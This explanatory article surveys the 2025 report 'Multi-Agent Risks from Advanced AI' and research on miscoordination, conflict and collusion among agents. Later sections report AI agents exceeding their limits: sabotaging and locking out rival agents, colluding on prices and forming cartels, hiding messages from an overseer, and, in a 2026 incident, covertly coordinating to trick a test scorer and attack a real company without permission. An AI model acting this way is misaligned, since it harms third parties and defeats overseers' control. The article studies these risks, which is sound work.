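# The 2025 report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" and the multi-agent systems research behind it

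## The report and how it sorts failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, is a technical report on what can go wrong when many advanced AI agents interact. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Trading programs on a stock exchange are an old example. A newer one is a team of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model makes the decisions, working on the same software.

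Researchers have studied such systems since the 1980s, long before language models. Their main meeting is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). A non-profit foundation, IFAAMAS, sponsors it every year and dates it to 2002, when three older meetings on agents merged. AAMAS's *Submission Instructions* for 2026 list topics including learning, game theory, planning, robotics, the simulation of societies, norms and institutions, and "Generative and Agentic AI". The field is growing fast. In the call for workshop papers for *The 25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS 2026)*, Papadopoulos (2026), one of the local chairs, reported 1,455 full submissions to the main track, around 50% more than in any earlier year.

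The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and runs research on cooperation involving AI systems, issued the 2025 report as its Technical Report #1 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv. It announced the report in *New Report*, a post of 19 February 2025. The report is not an AAMAS paper, but some of its co-authors link it to AAMAS. IFAAMAS's *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award* lists three of them as winners of the field's annual prize: Michael Wellman (2014), David Parkes (2017) and Vincent Conitzer (2021). Wellman led the section on information asymmetries, and the other two advised.

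The report has 44 named authors from universities, non-profits and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. The report grew out of discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. In December of that year, Hammond (2023) presented it as an "ongoing report" in a talk also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The main classification was already in place by then.

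### What is in and what is out

Hammond and colleagues cover a risk only if it first appears, becomes much harder to deal with, or changes in kind when several agents are involved. They leave out risks that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, including the problem that has had the most attention in AI safety, aligning a single system with what its principal intends. They also leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, and acknowledge this gap.

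Multi-agent risks need separate study mainly because solving alignment would not eliminate them. Two perfectly faithful agents whose principals want incompatible things can still end up in a conflict that badly harms both principals. Developers also mostly test AI systems in isolation, which can miss these risks. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network, and a group may be capable of things that none of its members can do alone.

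Parts of this argument are old. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul warned that as software grew and became more connected, it would show more unwanted emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that no component shows alone. Rushby notes in *Emergent Misbehavior* that Mogul's examples came mostly from operating systems and networks.

Hammond and colleagues name Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) as the work closest to their own. Manheim describes five multi-agent failure modes and traces all of them to over-optimisation, in which an agent pursues a measurable stand-in for its goal so hard that the stand-in stops tracking the goal. In Manheim's first model, a metric tracks the goal up to a threshold *a*. Past that point, further gains on the metric harm the goal. Agent *i* can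 move the metric by α<sub>i</sub>. Every α<sub>i</sub> is smaller than *a*, but their sum is larger, so the agents can together pass the threshold even though none of them would alone. Hammond and colleagues find this account helpful but too narrow, since it does not cover some of the mechanisms they care about.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace failures to how designers divide up a task. A designer has a specification for the whole system but can usually give each agent only a local one. They formally define emergence as what occurs when every agent meets its local specification but the system still violates the global one. In one of their test worlds, two agents must each pass through the same bottleneck to reach a target on the far side, but they plan their routes without regard to each other.

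Two research agendas from 2020 resemble the report more closely. Jesse Clifton wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, on how to avoid conflict between very powerful AI systems, and later co-led the report's section on conflict. Allan Dafoe and others proposed a field of "cooperative AI", which would build systems that help people and machines cooperate. Hammond and colleagues add to that agenda mainly by describing how cooperation breaks down and when cooperation is itself harmful.

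### Three failure modes

The classification rests on two questions about a group of agents. Do they share a goal? And do we want them to cooperate?

Agents that rank all the possible outcomes identically are in a common-interest setting. If we want them to cooperate, a failure to align their actions is miscoordination. Two agents that each want a prize only one of them can win have symmetric goals, but they rank the outcomes differently. They would have the same goal if they could only win the prize as a team. People seldom meet this standard, because even teammates care about who scores. Software can meet it easily, since one principal can give several agents exactly the same objective.

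Most real interactions are mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' goals partly agree and partly diverge. Hammond and colleagues call failures of cooperation in these settings conflict, which they define as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. They acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly. Their definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also a fishery that is exhausted without any quarrel among the people fishing it.

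The two definitions differ in whether they allow the size of a failure to be measured. In a common-interest setting, everyone agrees on the best outcome, so we can measure how far short of it the agents fell. Mixed-motive settings have no such shared standard, and the definition of conflict only separates outcomes on the Pareto frontier from those off it. It therefore covers both a war and a trade deal that could have been slightly better for both sides.

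If the agents' goals are completely opposed, the question of cooperation lapses, because whatever one side gains the other loses. (Hammond added in the 2023 talk that smaller groups inside such a game may still team up.)

Collusion is cooperation between agents that we do not want to cooperate. Rival sellers should compete, for example, and an AI system that checks another system's work should not be lenient. In ordinary usage the word implies secrecy and often a broken rule. Hammond and colleagues require neither, partly because it is hard to attribute intent to a simple pricing program and partly because existing law may not cover what such programs do. Agents with identical goals can also collude, if their shared goal is bad for everyone else.

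Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these come from incentives, and more capable agents may act on bad incentives more effectively.

### One game under three labels

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard small model of a mixed-motive setting, shows how the labels work. Agents A and B choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

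| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way, and by symmetry so does B. Mutual defection is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. But both agents would prefer (3, 3), so (1, 1) is off the Pareto frontier and counts as conflict, even though both played sensibly.

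The other three cells lie on the frontier, including the lopsided ones. At (5, 0) B does terribly, but any change that helps B makes A worse off. Conflict in this sense means waste, so an outcome can be grossly unfair without counting as conflict.

Now suppose A and B are two sellers. Cooperating means keeping prices high, defecting means undercutting the other seller, and the payoffs are profits. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) raises their joint profit from 2 to 6 at their customers' expense. The game between the sellers is the same as before, but the outcome that was a success is now collusion. If we add the customers as a third party, mutual undercutting moves onto the Pareto frontier, because any change from it hurts either the customers or one of the sellers. We can tell from the two agents' payoffs whether their goals coincide. But whether we want them to cooperate depends on who else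 counts, which someone has to decide from outside the game.

Illustrating miscoordination requires a different change to the game. If one company owns both agents and instructs each to maximise the company's total, each agent values the four cells at 6, 5, 5 and 2. Cooperating is then best whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Any result below 6 would be miscoordination, but it would happen only if an agent made a mistake. Common-interest problems are harder when several solutions are equally good, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, because agents can fail even if neither makes a mistake.

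### Seven risk factors

The failure modes classify what went wrong. For the mechanisms that bring a failure about, Hammond and colleagues have a separate list of risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, and may have reason to hide or misstate them.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in the links between them, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
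- Selection pressures: training, competition and the choices of users can favour agents that behave badly.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops that nobody can predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on good deals, and agents that can make them may use the ability for threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems can acquire goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
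- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weak points.

Hammond and colleagues stress that the list is not exhaustive and that a single episode can involve several entries. For example, two agents may come into conflict because each holds private information, escalate because each reacts to the other's last move, and then fail to make peace because neither can credibly promise to keep it. The 2023 talk had training data as an eighth factor, but the published version covers the bad habits that agents pick up from human data as part of the selection pressures factor.

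Some failures have little to do with the agents' goals and come from incompetence or vulnerability to attack. They don't fit any of the three modes, so Hammond and colleagues also use the list of risk factors to discuss them.

### The evidence behind the scheme

Thirteen short case studies illustrate the scheme. Three describe real events, seven summarise earlier research, and three report new experiments, which the co-authors ran only where they couldn't find a suitable event or published result. The real events all involve older kinds of automation, such as pricing software at petrol stations. The case studies of LLM agents are all experiments or simulations, and the new experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which were well behind the frontier by February 2025. These limits were hard to avoid because few advanced agents were interacting in the open at the time. As a result,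 the case studies mostly show that failures can happen and give little indication of how often they do.

Hammond and colleagues also tag each case with the failure modes and risk factors it represents. Five of the thirteen cases count as conflict, two as collusion and one as miscoordination. The other five have only risk factors.

Others have nevertheless found the three modes useful. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Foundation, Anderson still used them to weigh the dangers of multi-agent training. A student project, *Survey of Multi-agent LLM Evaluations*, used them to sort 32 papers that test groups of LLM agents. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, roughly half measured conflict and 5 measured collusion, with some papers counted more than once. The five on collusion all used party games. One person did the sorting and the search was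 incomplete, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the imbalance is large. Miscoordination, the mode tested most in that sample, is also the only one that Hammond and colleagues expect to shrink as agents improve.

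## Miscoordination and conflict between agents

Two agents with the same goal can fail without either making a mistake, as when each must choose which side of the road to drive on. This possibility matters for judging whether miscoordination will shrink as agents improve.

Suppose two drivers, A and B, meet on an unmarked road. Both want only to pass safely, which is worth 1 to each.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
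|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are equally good equilibria. But if A comes from a country that keeps left and B from one that keeps right, they score 0 together, although each has scored 1 in every encounter at home. Testing an agent only with partners of its own kind would never reveal the problem. Purely competitive games such as chess are easier to prepare an agent for. As Hammond and colleagues point out, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect the agent without knowing whom it will face.

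### Three classic answers

The oldest solution is to restrict the agents' choices in advance. In 1992, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that designers give artificial agents "social laws" that forbid certain actions to all of them. A law against keeping left deletes one row and one column of the table, leaving only the safe outcome where both keep right. This approach requires someone with the authority to bind every agent that might turn up, agents that can read the law, and someone who can enforce it.

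Often nobody has that authority. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met. Their example is a group of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them have no common language. To compare two agents, Stone and colleagues proposed drawing a competent team from a pool, removing a random member, and measuring how well the team does with each agent as the replacement. The teammates are fixed, perhaps because another company built them, so only the newcomer can adapt. Stone and Kraus analysed a simple case in which the newcomer knows more than its teammate and may do best by taking a worse action now so that the teammate learns from watching.

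*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies separately trained agents that must coordinate the first time they meet, without having watched each other play. In a game with ten levers, nine give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9, but only if both players pull the same lever. Agents that train by playing against copies of themselves settle on one of the nine, but separately trained agents settle on different ones. If two strangers each pick one of the nine levers worth 1 at random, their expected reward is only about 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

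Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method. Ordinary self-play trains a pair of strategies, π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>, to maximise their expected score J(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>). Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. A strategy that depends on an arbitrary label then scores badly in training, as it would with an unfamiliar partner.

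The researchers tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Adding a side task, in which the agents also learned to predict whether a card was playable, raised it to 22.07. The side task alone gave 17.65, so other-play accounts for only part of the improvement. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

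Other-play works only when something stands out, however. In the driving game, left and right are symmetric, so every strategy has an other-play value of ½. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that several incompatible strategies can all maximise the other-play score, and that the method has no consistent way to choose among them. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved the resulting method optimal for the formal problem. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one.

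Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiment on driving conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on US rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. A vision model described a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and each copy chose a manoeuvre. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, while two copies without fine-tuning blocked it in 2 of 40. The training almost guaranteed this result, since agents trained to yield to opposite sides will block the ambulance unless one of them departs from its training. Still, the experiment illustrates that specialising two agents can break coordination they had before.

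The two models also could not communicate. Agents with identical goals that can communicate can coordinate easily, because one can announce its move and the other can follow, and neither has a reason to lie. This is the main argument for expecting miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. Hammond and colleagues expect it to persist where communication is too slow, takes too many resources or is ruled out by privacy.

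### Conflict when goals differ

Communication helps less in mixed-motive settings, where agents may gain by lying or breaking a promise. Three of the ideas Hammond and colleagues draw on here come from AAMAS papers: sequential social dilemmas (2017), opponent shaping (2018) and safe Pareto improvements (2021). The three classic answers to miscoordination came from elsewhere. Stone and colleagues published their challenge at AAAI and Hu and colleagues other-play at ICML, both broader AI conferences, and social laws are older than AAMAS.

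In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single move. Real cooperation takes time and skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore studied games of many steps, in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. They sort the agents' strategies into cooperative and defecting ones, for example by how often an agent attacks, and measure the long-run payoffs. Call these R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a defector facing a cooperator, and S for that cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

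- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being the victim.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), so there is some reason to defect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 meets all of these conditions, with both greed and fear.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. A hit earns no reward, but the shooter then has the apples to itself. Agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce and less often when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it.

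Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, an early test of how capability affects conflict. Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that extra capability helps agents learn the harder behaviour, which is aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. If this holds more generally, whether smarter agents fight more will depend on whether fighting or cooperating is harder to learn in each case. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) still describe these dilemmas as a significant challenge for agents that learn by trial and error.

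### Steering how the other agent learns

One reason learning agents end up defecting is that each treats the other as part of the scenery. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, published at AAMAS the following year, had agents take account of the other's learning. Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the adjustable numbers that fix the two agents' strategies, and V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> their expected long-run rewards. A naive learner takes a small step, of size δ, in the direction that most increases its own reward:

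θ<sub>1</sub> ← θ<sub>1</sub> + δ ∇<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub>

The new rule, called LOLA, instead aims at the reward agent 1 will get after agent 2 has taken its own naive step, of size η. To a first approximation this adds one term:

θ<sub>1</sub> ← θ<sub>1</sub> + δ ∇<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + δη (∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub>

The factor ∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>1</sub> measures how agent 1's reward changes when agent 2 changes its strategy, and ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub> measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. Together they push agent 1 towards strategies that teach agent 2 to behave in ways that benefit agent 1. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat is one such strategy. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so the partner learns that it gets more reward by cooperating.

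Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and the naive learners −1.98, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. LOLA agents are still selfish, though, and when one was paired with a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 while its partner averaged −1.54.

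The LOLA rule assumes that the partner learns naively, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to steer the other but doesn't account for the other's steering. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA requires knowing how the partner learns, depends on noisy calculations, and looks only one step ahead. Later methods avoid some of these problems by learning from experience how a partner responds over a longer period. When Hammond and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had really transferred opponent shaping to LLM agents.

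### Making a clash harmless

Shaping takes many rounds, so it doesn't suit conflicts that happen only once. Binding promises could help, but they can also make matters worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If neither can verify the other's commitment until after making its own, both are stuck with incompatible demands. Negotiating a compromise beforehand can also fail, because if each side expects to win the confrontation, no split looks like an improvement to both.

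*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a way for two sides to improve the outcome without agreeing on who would win. In the paper's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each delegates the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. A country is always better off with an army, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

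The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with exactly the same structure as before, and should play it the same way. Only the real consequences differ:

| Choices (country 1, country 2) | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
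| Demand, demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The change is a safe Pareto improvement because neither country can end up worse off, whatever the representatives would have done, and both gain if there would otherwise have been a war. This assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, and that strategies nobody would rationally choose make no difference. The instructions must also be visible, binding and conditional on the other side doing the same, because a country that disarms alone risks invasion.

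Later work makes such deals easier to reach. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) let agents' programs renegotiate a bad outcome and showed that, under mild conditions on players' beliefs, every player prefers to have this option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) added side payments in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In their version of Chicken, where two players can each dare or swerve, the deal moves every payoff halfway towards 5. If both dare, each player then gets −2 instead of −9, and a player who would have won 5 still gets 5. In randomly generated games, side payments made safe improvements available considerably more often than earlier methods did. All of this work is theory and simulation, and it assumes that agents can make promises that others can check.

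### Do more capable agents coordinate better?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests groups of much newer agents, all versions of Anthropic's model Claude. In one experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried telling the agents to form their own teams, assigning the teams, and making one agent CEO. These instructions made little difference, and the games were all bad.

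In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because their agents avoided each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

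Miscoordination fell from one generation of models to the next, as Hammond and colleagues predicted, but partly because the agents avoided contact, which doesn't help on a task whose parts depend on one another. The older models failed even though they had a forum the whole time, which suggests that communication is not enough. Similarity between agents doesn't always help either. The untuned driving models did well because their task required them to match, but when 30 copies of one model started work on the fantasy game simultaneously, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

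Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment fits the prediction less well. Four agents with the same goal choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all hold favour the wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among them. They discuss the choice and then vote. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of every other model tested did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the task was easy. Performance rose with capability, but most of the gain came with one model, and even that model did worse in a group than alone.

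### Shared resources

A natural way to test for conflict is to give agents a shared resource that they can use up. Hammond and colleagues report results from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and others in which groups of LLM agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Anthropic's newer example is a queue for computing jobs with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Hammond and colleagues would class this as conflict, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs done and all could have done better by making requests less often. Anthropic attributes the problem mainly to the agents' similarity. A tactic that would be harmless from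 one agent overwhelms the system when every agent uses it at the same time. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum for agreeing on rules, but communication doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected together. The queue result shows that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. Anthropic gives figures for a single run and doesn't compare models, so we can't tell whether greater capability makes the problem better or worse.

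### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The incompatible-goals experiment compares models. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They shut down rivals' programs, locked rivals out of the machine and disguised their own work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent shut out the rest), passivity (all but one gave up), truce, and no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first won by force and then backed down. Agents that made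 peace often cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave way. One agent proposed measures that sounded neutral but favoured its own language.

Whether this is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it depends on what we take as the agents' goals. Suppose an agent scores 1 if the software ends up in its language and 0 otherwise. An endless fight gives (0, 0, 0), which is off the Pareto frontier, since one agent could have won without lowering the others' scores, so it counts as conflict. A victory by force gives (1, 0, 0), which is on the frontier, so it doesn't count. If all three agents stand down and call a human, the score is (0, 0, 0) again, so the most responsible ending counts as conflict. The definition gives sensible verdicts only if we score what the principals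 presumably care about, such as working software, undamaged machines and a chance to correct contradictory orders. Someone must therefore first decide how far an agent's goal goes beyond its literal instructions.

On that broader scoring, the oldest models ended worst and Mythos 5 ended best, so the results don't support a simple rule that conflict gets worse with capability. More capable agents are still a concern, because Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. On a live system, an hour of lockout could do harm that a later truce doesn't undo. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from capability, since the newer models' alignment training differed too. All three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may make it easier to guess what a rival would accept.

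## Collusion and emergent behaviour in groups of agents

The agents in Anthropic's programming-language dispute did best when they stopped fighting. Sellers in a market can also gain by not competing with each other, but at their customers' expense.

### Prices that stay above cost

Suppose two sellers buy the same product for 10 a unit, and 100 customers a day go to whichever seller is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both charge 14, each earns 200 a day. A seller that drops to 13.99 takes every customer and earns 399. The other then has reason to charge 13.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is at or just above 10. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

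When sellers set prices every day, cutting the price can lose money overall. If the rival responds to a cut by charging 10 from then on, the seller that made the cut gains 199 on the first day and loses 200 on every later day. Sellers can therefore keep prices high without any agreement. Software makes this easier because a rival that reacts within minutes leaves almost no time to profit from a cut.

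Learning programs can find collusive strategies without anyone intending it. In simulations published in 2020, Calvano and co-authors had simple trial-and-error learners set prices repeatedly. The programs did not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. They punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues, citing the 2020 working-paper version of a study by Assad and co-authors, report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. In that study, margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, and in two-station markets they rose only if both stations adopted the software. This pattern is the best reason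 to suspect collusion, since software that only predicted demand better should also help a monopolist. The evidence is still indirect, because Assad and co-authors had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing and could not see the programs' strategies.

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight LLM agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny using the public board that listed them. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it doesn't report price levels for those runs. Identical sellers in full competition would also end up with identical prices, so whether this was collusion depends on how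 far above cost the prices stayed.

If prices did stay well above cost, closing private channels won't prevent collusion, because rivals can see the same prices as customers. Monitoring private channels also has limits. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others in which GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Training may matter more. Anderson notes that Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

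### Sensible learners that destabilise each other

Pricing programs may never settle on a stable price. In 2011, two bots on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Simple rules can produce this result. If one seller always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, both prices rise by about 24% each round, and a $100 book passes $24 million within 60 rounds.

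Agents that learn in a standard way can drive each other off course too. Let agent 1 choose a number *x* and try to raise the product *xy*, while agent 2 chooses *y* and tries to lower it. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. At each step, both agents move a little in the direction that helps them, given the other's current choice:

x′ = x + ηy

y′ = y − ηx

Here η is the size of the step. If we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel:

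x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so a smaller η slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.1, the agents circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and finish each lap about 37% farther from it.

Small changes to the rules can fix the problem. If the agents take turns, so that agent 2 responds to *x*′ instead of *x*, they keep circling without drifting away. If both use the LOLA rule, which accounts for the other agent's next step, agent 1's update gains the term −η²x and agent 2's gains −η²y. The growth factor becomes 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1, so the agents spiral inwards.

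Hammond and colleagues list cycles as a destabilising dynamic, along with feedback loops, sudden shifts in the behaviour of a whole system, and chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction is impossible. The spiral above isn't chaotic, since a one-line formula predicts its size exactly. Neither Anthropic's experiments nor the reports on OpenAI's agents discussed below document chaos among frontier systems. The equations don't apply directly to most LLM agents, because these agents adapt to one another by reading messages and don't retrain while they work.

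### A candidate for emergent agency

Emergent agency is the risk that harmless systems jointly gain new capabilities or goals. Hammond and colleagues cite works that include Calvano's price simulations, Motwani's hidden-message experiments and Mogul's paper on software, but they cite no incident for this risk that involved a group of advanced AI agents.

A possible case of emergent group behaviour came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation. In May, during training, one of them left a note on an internal service asking whether other agents had a file it was missing. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the agent asked because researchers had failed to provide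 the file. Other agents began using the service as a message board. OpenAI erased the board in early July while dealing with an outage, before the people leading the response understood what it was. Within days, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had built another.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety lab Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn enough about the test's automatic scorer to trick it.

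The evidence for a new group capability is strong. Agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments. They developed mailboxes, vetoes and eventually a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones, even with a long time to work. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own run had ended, even though they risked failing their own task and could gain nothing from it.

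The evidence for a new group goal is weaker. Some agents put the group first. One gave up a large remaining budget after others urged it to "sacrifice" its run. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". But most agents already wanted to get past the scorer when they came to the board. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The tools tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group.

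Agents had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would accept, but a mistaken belief spread among them that it would also check how they had obtained those answers. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores, as OpenAI points out. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes how later agents accepted an earlier agent's misreading of the test, and treats this as a case of ideas evolving as they pass from agent to agent.

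These findings depend heavily on AI tools. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also didn't have time to check the motive tags carefully. Public descriptions went beyond the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' activity as the work of several "civilizations". Critics replied that this description drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility.

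### Did the group make the agents worse?

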